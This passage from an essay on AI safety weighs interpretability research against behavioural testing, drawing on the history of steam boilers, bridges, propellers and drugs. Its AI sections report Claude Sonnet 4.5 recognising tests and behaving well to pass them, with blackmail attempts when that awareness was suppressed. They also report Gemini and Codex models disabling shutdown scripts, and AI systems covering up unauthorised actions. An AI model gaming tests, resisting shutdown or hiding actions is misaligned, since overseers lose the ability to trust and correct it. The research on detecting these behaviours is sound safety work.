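Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher whose work influenced Charbel-Raphaël, proposed a standard for settling such disagreements. *EIS II* (Casper, 2023) tells a parable that starts from a real failure. In 2015, users found that Google's image-recognition software often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher called Alice puts enormous effort into tracing the neurons and weights involved. Her explanation is imperfect, and when someone edits the model based on it, the model labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows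 nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few images of Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining the model, which mostly fixes the problem.

Casper concludes that interpretability is one tool among many and shouldn't be judged by an easier standard than the others. An explanation is useful to engineers if they can use it to predict correctly how the model will handle new inputs, edit the model successfully or replace the network with a simpler program. It also has to be competitive with other ways of doing the same job. In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper discussed a benchmark that applies this idea to Trojans, faults that make a network misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. Researchers plant the Trojans themselves, so they can check whether an interpretability tool has found the right answer.

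The parable can't show how often Bob's approach beats Alice's, because Casper made up both repairs. One commenter noted that Google's real solution, at least until 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. This removed the offensive label without anyone having to understand the network.

In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper judged Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders by the same standard. He had listed things the next paper might achieve and given each a probability, *p*. The paper gained 1 − *p* points for each thing it achieved and lost *p* points for each it didn't. If his probabilities were right, the expected score was zero, but the paper scored −0.74. Casper thought its examples were useful for science but didn't show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other tools for finding and fixing faults. He later wrote that interpretability had only just begun to meet his standard,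 citing the AlphaZero chess study. Sharkey, Casper and colleagues also say that many of the practical benefits of interpretability depend on solving open problems.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to the view that analysis is overrated because engineers should go by results. He compares AI researchers who see no need for theory to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. People may reasonably doubt a new theory, but he thinks doubting theories in general is a bad long-term bet, because deep causal theories lead to new techniques and products. He also defends research that has yet to prove itself by pointing out that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, the same history LeCun used to defend methods without a theory.

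Potts gives a good reason to fund interpretability research, but a company deciding whether to release a model next month needs tools that work now. Casper's standard is the right one for that decision. Potts concedes that safety improvements have so far come mostly from behavioural tests, rough adjustments to training and good software design. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The problem showed up in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the sycophancy.

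### Trusting people without inspecting their brains

People already rely on others whose thinking they can't inspect. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another. A driving examiner can decide who drives safely without such explanations. Customers trust a bank without knowing what its employees are thinking. In one way, an AI model is easier to test than a person or a bank, since developers can put identical copies of it in the same situation thousands of times.

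However, a driving test works partly because examiners already know so much about people. They can assume that the driver wants to avoid a crash, and that someone who stops at red lights in one town will do so in another. Developers have no comparable experience with a new kind of model, which may pass a test for a strange reason, such as a word on an X-ray. Every copy of a model also has the same fault, unlike a fault in a single driver. Trust in organisations depends on more than their outward behaviour too. Auditors read a bank's internal records, and some inspectors arrive unannounced because people may behave differently when they expect a check.

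### What the tests would have to cover

A clean set of test results puts an upper limit on how often a model is likely to fail. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests, chosen at random from the situations the model will meet in use, and sees no serious failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is below 5% when *p* is more than about 3/*n*. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000, so a model that has a million conversations a day could still fail seriously in up to 300 of them. To show that failures are rarer than one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion clean tests.

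Developers can automate a lot of testing, but it is harder to make the tests resemble real use. Suppose a fraction *s* of real situations are unlike anything in the tests, and the model fails in at most a fraction *p* of the rest. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as (1 − *s*)*p* + *s*, because it might fail in every situation unlike the tests. If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *s* is 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, or about 100 times *p*. More tests of the same kind would lower *p* but not *s*.

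Tests can also give the wrong answer if they share a flaw with the training data. *How transparency changed over time* describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were most likely to die, to help a hospital decide whom to admit. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the records, they did die less often, but only because hospitals had treated them aggressively. Testing the model on other patients from the same records would have made this prediction look correct. Researchers caught the mistake because they were using a model people could read.

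Testers can do better by deliberately looking for failures. Charbel-Raphaël discusses a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built to catch text describing injuries. Its failure rate on ordinary data was only about 0.003%. The researchers also trained it on examples that people had devised to fool it. After this extra training, people with a rewriting tool could still find a new failure in about 26 minutes, compared with 13 minutes before.

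Some current models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model does this and behaves differently as a result, none of these methods is reliable, because even a million passed tests would show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

For testing to be enough, the tests must cover every kind of situation in which a failure could do unacceptable harm, and there must be enough of them to show that such failures are acceptably rare. The people or programs that grade the results must be able to recognise a harmful answer. The model must also behave the same way in use as it does in tests. Developers don't need to understand how the model works if these conditions hold, but they need good reasons to believe that they do.

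A tool with a narrow job, such as sorting post, can nearly meet these conditions. Developers of a general assistant can't anticipate everything users will ask, but they can release it gradually and correct faults as they appear, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works only if the early failures are small enough to recover from, and MIRI doubts that they would be with superhuman AI.

If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would have large teams of people and AIs attack the model, and he would rely mainly on their findings in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Amodei hopes interpretability could help set bounds on the errors a model might make. If it could do so for situations that no test covered, it would give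 developers assurance they can't get by adding more tests of the same kind.

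## The argument for partial understanding aimed at particular safety problems

Some interpretability researchers no longer expect to explain whole networks soon, but they don't think testing is enough. They think partial understanding is useful when it helps solve a specific safety problem, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. On this view, researchers should choose the problem first, then learn as much about the network as the problem requires. Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards this position, Google DeepMind's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026.

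### Why DeepMind's team stopped trying to explain whole networks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) announced that DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, had given up the goal of fully reverse engineering neural networks. The team now wanted to work directly on problems that developers need to solve before AGI arrives.

The team was disappointed by how little progress it and everyone else had made towards full explanations. Superposition makes features hard to separate, although Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the evidence for superposition. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may also compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the component normally does. And current models reason at length, hold conversations and use outside tools, which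 is much harder to trace than the prediction of a single token.

Before 2025, researchers had discussed whether a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, but they had seen only minor signs of this. Now they could study it in commercial models. They had also become better at training a model to have a particular fault, such as a hidden goal, so that they could check an explanation against a known answer.

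Nanda, Engels and colleagues think networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also matter for performance. Interpretability research has done well with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to ignore the messy part or look for ways to limit the harm it could do. This is reasonable for explaining a behaviour already observed, but riskier for showing that a model has no dangerous behaviour, because Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right that safety failures often come from unusual cases that no simple rule covers.

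The team called reverse engineering one bet among several, but thought that most additional researchers would achieve more by working on defined problems. It advised this partly because it wants research to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. Critics reply that breakthroughs seldom come from research planned this way, and team members disagree about how much open-ended work to do.

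### Starting from a task and trying simple methods first

Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found ways to reduce reconstruction error without knowing what a smaller error would let anyone do. It now starts with a real goal, which it calls a North Star, and then chooses a proxy task, a problem with a measurable result that researchers can work on with today's models.

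For example, developers can't tell how safe future models are if those models behave well only during tests. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when they are tested. Researchers can't try this on models that don't exist yet, so the proxy task is to take a current model that behaves differently when it recognises a test and see whether they can suppress the effect.

A proxy task is useful only if success would make a researcher more confident of reaching the real goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly writes that it should lie. This detector could get a perfect score on a badly chosen benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

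Once researchers have a task, the DeepMind team tells them to try the simplest methods first. They can change the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, or use probes and steering. They can also start the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is", and see how it continues. They should develop a new technique only if these methods fail. Simple methods give results sooner, and every added complication brings more settings to choose and more places for bugs. Casper also wanted researchers to compare interpretability tools with simpler alternatives, but after building the tool rather than before.

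### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. By the team's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. This happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them, not because it had become perfectly safe.

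A group led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic used steering to reduce this recognition. The most effective steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When the researchers subtracted it from the activations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. After 1,000 clean tests, the 3/*n* limit on the failure rate would have been 0.3%, far below 8%. More realistic tests might help, but they are hard to make. This is partly because models can recognise text that another language model wrote, which rules out most of the easy ways to make them.

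The figure of 8% is much less certain than the conclusion that 0% was misleading. The steering only partly solved the problem, so the model may still have recognised some tests. But the vector might have contained something related to misalignment as well as test awareness, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt that this happened but say researchers need to check for it. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but not whether this vector mixes the two concepts.

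The measured rate of misconduct also depends on the choice of vector. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours Lindsey's group studied. A researcher who tried many vectors and kept the one that produced the most misconduct would get an inflated figure. The DeepMind team therefore recommends choosing a vector for how well it suppresses test awareness, without trying to raise or lower the rate of misconduct. The team also considers today's alignment tests highly contrived, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with customers.

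Lindsey's group did this without knowing how the model recognises a test. It had found a direction that causally influences behaviour, which falls well short of a mechanistic account but was enough to show that Anthropic couldn't take its test results at face value.

Anthropic later built a tool that can find test awareness even when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training improves the reconstruction, which favors descriptions that contain useful information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed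 to cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

In the DeepMind team's second example, researchers explained alarming behaviour without looking inside the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, where it had to run a command to get each new problem. They told the model that after it ran this command, the system would shut down before the series was finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was also in the terminal, and sometimes did so even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down".

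This could have been a sign that the model wanted to keep running. Examining the internals of such a large model takes a lot of resources, so the team first read its written reasoning. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused by two instructions it couldn't follow at once, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it sometimes put the problems first. If so, stating clearly which instruction took priority should change its behaviour. When the team rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. Nanda, Engels and colleagues stopped there because the simple method had worked.

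The rewritten prompt tested the explanation, because a clearer order of priorities would have been less likely to stop Gemini if it had been trying to preserve itself. But a model that recognised the setup as a test might also comply once the instructions made the desired answer obvious, and Sonnet 4.5 shows that this is a realistic concern. The explanation also may not apply to other models. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The DeepMind team suspects that a model specialised for programming may treat the script as a coding puzzle, but it couldn't investigate this because it had no access to the models' internals.

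The team concluded from the Gemini case that studying a model's internals is not inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, although it had once thought so. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, and the team thinks rigour comes from trying to disprove an explanation and comparing several sources of evidence.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, a year after the DeepMind statement, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The company's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

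The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction, not only by breaking networks into their smallest parts. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, which would be closer to deliberate design than finding faults in a finished model.

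Lindsey gives two reasons based on the behaviour of recent models. First, written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, Anthropic has real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led it to act as it did.

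The first reason makes the Gemini case a weaker guide to future models. The DeepMind team could explain Gemini's behaviour with little effort because the model wrote down the conflict between its instructions. If a later model resolves such a conflict without writing about it, researchers who follow the team's rule will still read its reasoning first, but they will more often need tools that examine the model's internals.

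### Judging research by what people can do with it

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a standard for the whole field. They call research actionable if its insights about a model lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. Even a good explanation of a fault that everyone already knew how to fix would therefore not qualify.

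The standard has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions for changing a model score high. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action works. A paper that proposes a detailed repair nobody has tried can score high on concreteness but low on validation. The chess concepts from AlphaZero and Anthropic's use of activations in a safety audit of Claude are among the examples that score high on both.

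Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name the people who could use a result, test it on large models and realistic data, and compare it with standard methods such as prompting and further training. They also want evidence that an intervention doesn't damage the model's other abilities. Current research often falls short of this. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. The standard resembles Casper's, except that Orgad and colleagues don't expect every study to have an immediate use, since others can build on exploratory work.

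Research that meets much of this standard can still leave most of a network unexplained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons in openly available models could help with safety work. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with labelled examples should probably train a classifier, but one without them might use the neurons.

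Their most useful result for developers concerns unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, here about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped reveal how it was hidden. A developer who only asked the model questions could conclude that the knowledge was gone.

### Whether measurable tasks drive out understanding

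When research is judged by tasks, researchers may do whatever improves the score. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay responding to the DeepMind statement, argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and measurable interventions, because work on the second displaces work on the first. It concludes that researchers should "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

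The essay cites natural language autoencoders as an example of a method that fails in two ways. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the model that writes the descriptions may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. Checking the descriptions with independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, helps with invented thoughts but doesn't make the descriptions traceable.

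*Balancing Rigor and Utility* is a more sympathetic critique. It accepts the DeepMind approach but asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task no longer reflects the real goal. The DeepMind team tells researchers to check their own tasks regularly for flaws, but the paper asks when and how they should do this, and who should be responsible.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in the DeepMind statement. They argue that a task can measure understanding itself if it requires researchers to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, researchers can test the claim that a single direction in the activations controls refusal by removing that direction and checking whether the model answers requests it would normally refuse.

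In a project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a reasoning model learns from being trained to work through problems at length. They compared its predictions with those of the base model it was made from. The predictions differed mostly at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When given the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well.

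This suggested that the base model already had the skill and that training had mainly taught it when to use that skill. If so, the base model should do much better if something told it when to reconsider. The researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally signalled it to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supported the explanation because the explanation had predicted this improvement.

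A correct prediction is weaker evidence if researchers searched for something that would make it come true. Many steering vectors will stop a model from saying "I don't know", so finding one proves little. The DeepMind team gave more weight to a case in which researchers first found features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing. They discovered only afterwards that steering with them could make the model invent answers or claim not to know easy ones.

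Another way to prevent cheating is to have different people set the problem and solve it. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. This task was still flawed because the second group's dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the job was a clever text search. On an automated benchmark of the same general kind, AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders did better than the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the training data. Improving the task in this way partly solves the problem of cheating.

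These examples show that researchers can pursue both understanding and measurable results. But predictions test only the explanations someone has proposed. A researcher can predict the effect of removing the refusal direction and still not know how much of the network remains unexplained, or whether the unexplained part is dangerous. If funders and employers reward only success on tasks, fewer people will have a reason to investigate what remains unexplained.

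### Deliberate choices in some parts of the design

If partial understanding is enough to solve particular problems, developers can make some choices deliberately and settle others by trial and error. The DeepMind team did not need a full explanation of Gemini to rewrite its prompt. It made the change because it had an explanation for the model's behaviour, and it could predict the effect beforehand. Someone choosing an unlearning method could likewise use Shone and Dunlap's findings, without fully understanding the model, to reject a method that performs well on tests but leaves the knowledge in place.

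The Sonnet 4.5 case improved a decision about a finished model more than it improved the model's design. Anthropic learned that the test results were unreliable, but not which training data or objectives would have produced a model that behaves the same way in tests and in use. Orgad and colleagues hope interpretability will eventually connect such choices to their effects, but they say developers still improve architectures largely by trial and error.

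Developers also have to notice a problem before they can aim research at it. Anthropic investigated because a fall to exactly 0% was surprising. If test awareness had lowered the measured rate from 8% to 5%, the result might have looked like ordinary progress from better training.

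## What the history of engineering shows

Both sides cite older technologies. LeCun used the steam engine to show that an invention can come before its theory, while Olah compared AI developers to people who build bridges without analysing them. Steam boilers, bridges, propellers and medicines all became safer over time. For each, one can ask what the makers understood and whether the safety came from theory, testing, rules or safety margins (making something stronger than it should need to be).

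### Steam boilers

James Watt's steam engines ran at low pressure, from 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt thought higher pressures were too dangerous, but his patent expired in 1800 and other engineers soon built high-pressure engines. Their boilers often exploded, especially on steamboats. By one official estimate, 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

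Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, used the history of steam engines to warn software engineers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). Steam engineers quickly learned how steam acted in the cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt when the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames this partly on the engineers' poor understanding of boilers and partly on their assumption that operators would be careful and competent.

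Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives examples of how wrong that assumption was. Some operators put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure. A factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers underneath four storeys of workers. A better theory of steam would not have prevented either practice.

In the 1830s, the US government paid for the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate boiler explosions. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache experimented for about five years and blew up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure,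 and that adding water to very hot steam lowered the pressure, whereas a popular theory predicted a violent increase. These experiments tested explanations of why boilers exploded, so they produced understanding as well as test results.

The findings spread slowly. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and most people on the rivers didn't know about it until the government published long extracts in 1849. By then, steamboats on the western rivers had already become much safer. Langlois and colleagues calculated that explosions fell from an average of about 44 per billion person-miles (one person travelling one mile) in 1825–29 to about 8 in 1848–52.

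They attribute the improvement mostly to gradual changes in equipment and in how owners ran their boats. For example, boilers usually exploded at or near docks. The pump that supplied a boiler with water ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fire went on heating the boiler. A separate pump, which boatmen called the "doctor", solved this problem. The boatmen knew from experience that low water often preceded explosions, although they didn't know why.

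Rules helped too, but only when they required a useful test. An 1838 law required boiler inspections without specifying what inspectors should check, and it had no measurable effect. An 1852 law required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure, which was capped at 110 psi. It also required a locked safety valve and let inspectors license engineers. Explosions fell to about 2 per billion person-miles in 1853–60. After allowing for the existing trend, the age of the boats and crowding, Langlois and colleagues estimated that the law reduced the explosion rate by roughly 65% (a change of −1.05 in its natural logarithm). They found smaller effects when they used 1854 or 1856 as the starting date, so other changes in the 1850s may account for some of the reduction.

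The pressure test was behavioural, in that an inspector could carry it out without knowing why boilers exploded. But it depended on the physical fact that a boiler able to hold 165 psi should also hold 110 psi, so one test covered every lower pressure until the metal weakened. It was also fairly safe, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam, so a weak boiler would normally leak or crack instead of exploding.

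British factories became safer with much less regulation. Boiler explosions on land killed at least 710 people in the 1860s, but Bartrip found that deaths began to fall around 1870, even though industry was using many more boilers. The Boiler Explosions Act came only in 1882, and it required investigations after explosions, not inspections to prevent them. Makers had begun replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865 and had improved their riveting. Private companies also inspected some boilers, though fewer than one in five in 1870. Bartrip thinks that the steel, the riveting and the inspections may all have contributed, along with more careful managers and better medical treatment.

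Leveson gives more of the credit to high standards, which she says Britain finally enforced late in the nineteenth century. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. That year, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915. The difference between the two countries is evidence that standards prevent deaths, though Bartrip's history shows that they need not be laws.

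The history of boilers therefore suggests that understanding improves safety, but not that it must come first. Designers' ignorance of why boilers exploded led to deaths and made early safety devices less effective. However, the risk fell substantially before most of the people who built and ran steamboats could explain the explosions correctly.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Suspension bridge designers in the 1930s used deflection theory to calculate how a bridge's cables and deck share a load as they change shape. The theory worked well for the forces it covered, and it showed that long bridges could carry traffic with much lighter decks than engineers had thought necessary. Leon Moisseiff, a leading expert on the theory, applied it to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. The main span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide and 350 times as long as the deck's girders were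 deep. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 42 miles per hour twisted the deck until it broke.

The US government asked three engineers to investigate the collapse. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, concluded that the bridge could safely resist the static forces that designers usually considered, including a steady wind. It failed because the wind made it oscillate. A bridge that is rigid enough for static forces isn't necessarily rigid enough for dynamic ones, and this bridge was far more flexible than any other long suspension bridge.

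Earlier engineers had known about the danger. Wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge to withstand it. According to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, by Washington State's transport department, the designers of the 1930s had forgotten these failures or blamed them on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Clark Eldridge, an engineer on the Tacoma project, had first proposed a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, whereas Moisseiff's girders were only 8 feet deep. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's design think a bridge built to it would still be standing.

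In this case, a better theory helped make a bridge less safe. It accurately predicted the effects of traffic, which gave designers the confidence to leave out stiffness that had also protected older bridges from the wind. Anyone who designs with partial understanding runs this risk. A developer who can explain some of a neural network's mechanisms might drop a precaution that also protected against problems in the mechanisms they can't explain.

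People who think testing is enough can point to another of the investigators' conclusions. The investigators had "no doubt" that engineers already knew enough to design safe suspension bridges of any practicable length, and expected further research to make bridges cheaper (quoted in Griggs 2022, which reproduces the full list). Engineers could make up for what they didn't know about wind by spending more on steel to build heavier, stiffer decks.

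The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep and open grates that let the wind through. The government now requires wind-tunnel tests of a model for every bridge built with federal money. WSDOT says experts still disagree about exactly why the first bridge fell. Engineers have managed without a complete explanation because they know that wind can make a deck twist, so they know what to test and strengthen. Designers who thought wind hardly mattered had little reason to test for its effects or strengthen bridges against it.

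Tacoma Narrows may be part of a pattern of major bridge failures about every 30 years. Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle* lists failures in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and about 1970. In *Patterns of Failure* (American Institute of Steel Construction, 2006), the engineer and historian Henry Petroski discusses the same pattern and suggests that London's Millennium Bridge may have continued it. The footbridge closed three days after opening in 2000 because it swayed alarmingly from side to side. Its designers had allowed for the downward force of people's steps but not for the slight sideways push.

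Five failures are too few to establish a 30-year cycle, and the Millennium Bridge didn't collapse. The explanation for the failures is more convincing than the cycle. After a type of bridge had succeeded for many years, engineers made it longer or lighter without checking whether their old assumptions still held. Petroski doubts that better theories will prevent this, since long success makes people overconfident whether or not they have a theory.

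### Propellers

Aircraft designers found a more careful way to work without a good theory. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti describes the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. Theories of the time could not predict a propeller's performance accurately enough for designers, so Durand and Lesley made many model propellers, varying features such as pitch and blade shape one at a time or in combination, and measured each model's performance in a wind tunnel. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation.

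Durand and Lesley recorded how bad propeller designs performed as well as good ones. This was more informative than keeping only the propeller that scored best, because an aircraft designer could use the results to predict the effect of a change. None of this required knowing exactly how air flowed around the blades.

They did need some theory to apply the results to full-size aircraft. For propellers of the same shape, efficiency depends mainly on the ratio *J* = *V*/(*nD*), where *V* is the speed of the air, *n* is the number of turns per second and *D* is the diameter. Suppose a model 3 feet across turns 30 times a second in air moving at 60 feet per second. Its *J* is 60/(30 × 3), or about 0.67. A 9-foot propeller turning 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 120 feet per second has the same *J*, 120/(20 × 9), so the model's efficiency is a good estimate of the full-size propeller's.

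The ratio doesn't account for everything. For instance, when the blade tips approach the speed of sound, the flow changes and efficiency drops. This effect doesn't appear in tests of a slow-turning model, even if its *J* is correct. Durand and Lesley also compared their results with measurements from full-size propellers in flight, which was a way to find out how far the models could be trusted.

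Durand and Lesley gave designers reliable predictions mostly by measuring, which is a serious problem for the view that design without mechanistic understanding is guesswork. But they measured efficiency, so their results don't show that the same method would find a rare fault nobody was measuring, such as a crack that forms after months of vibration.

### Aspirin and thalidomide

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors knew what it did for their patients long before anyone knew how it worked. In 1971, John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation.

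In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Using aspirin as an example, he points out that doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain, and that plausible explanations in medicine often turn out to be wrong or incomplete. A careful trial can show that a treatment does more good than harm even if nobody knows how it works. London therefore thinks regulators should ask for strong evidence that an AI system is accurate at a particular task, and limit its use to that task. He doesn't think they should accept a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

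The later history of aspirin supports him. Once researchers knew about prostaglandins, they found that aspirin blocks two related enzymes. Blocking one eases pain and inflammation, while blocking the other can damage the stomach. Drug companies then designed medicines to block only the first. One of these, rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), was easier on the stomach, but a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. The explanation that guided the design was correct but incomplete, and it took a trial to reveal the harm.

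Testing had missed a danger of aspirin too. In the early 1980s, after people had been taking aspirin for more than 80 years, studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Researchers found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who didn't, and Vane's discovery had not led anyone to predict it. Doctors stopped giving aspirin to most children, and the illness nearly disappeared.

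The German company Grünenthal started selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. The company promoted it as unusually safe because even enormous doses didn't kill laboratory rodents, but it had not properly tested the drug's effects during pregnancy. About 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations before companies withdrew it in 1961 and 1962.

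Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it because the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. She didn't know at the time that the drug harmed unborn children, let alone how. In 1962, Congress passed a law that required stronger evidence for new drugs. Researchers didn't identify the main protein that thalidomide acts on until 2010. Doctors now prescribe the drug for some cancers, under strict rules to prevent pregnancy.

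London could fairly reply that better tests and a cautious regulator would have been enough to prevent the thalidomide disaster, without an explanation of how the drug works. Still, someone has to think of testing a drug in pregnancy, just as someone had to think of testing a bridge in the wind. That doesn't require knowing exactly how thalidomide works, but it helps to know that a drug can pass from a mother to her unborn child.

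### Whether AI meets the conditions that made testing work

Testing was enough, or nearly enough, when four conditions held:

- **Repeatable trials:** Durand and Lesley could measure a propeller as often as they liked, and a drug trial can include thousands of patients.
- **Stable behaviour:** A boiler was as strong in use as it had been during its inspection, at least for a while, and holding a high pressure was good evidence that it would hold a lower one.
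- **Bounded failures:** The worst accidents killed many people, but the survivors could investigate and change the design.
- **Time to learn:** Engineers and doctors could correct their mistakes before the technology spread too widely or changed too much.

Both sides accept that trained AI systems allow repeatable trials, though they disagree about whether the inputs resemble real use.

The sides disagree more about stability. Someone who favours testing can say that a model's weights don't corrode, so a released model stays the same until its developer changes it. On the other side, a boiler that holds at high pressure will also hold at a lower one, but a model that succeeds at a hard task may fail at an easier one. A language model can write a working program and still get the order of 9.11 and 9.9 wrong. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5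 did. And when a company trains a larger model with a familiar method, it extends an established design, much as Moisseiff did. Scaling laws are about as useful to the company as *J* was to propeller designers, but only for predicting the new model's loss.

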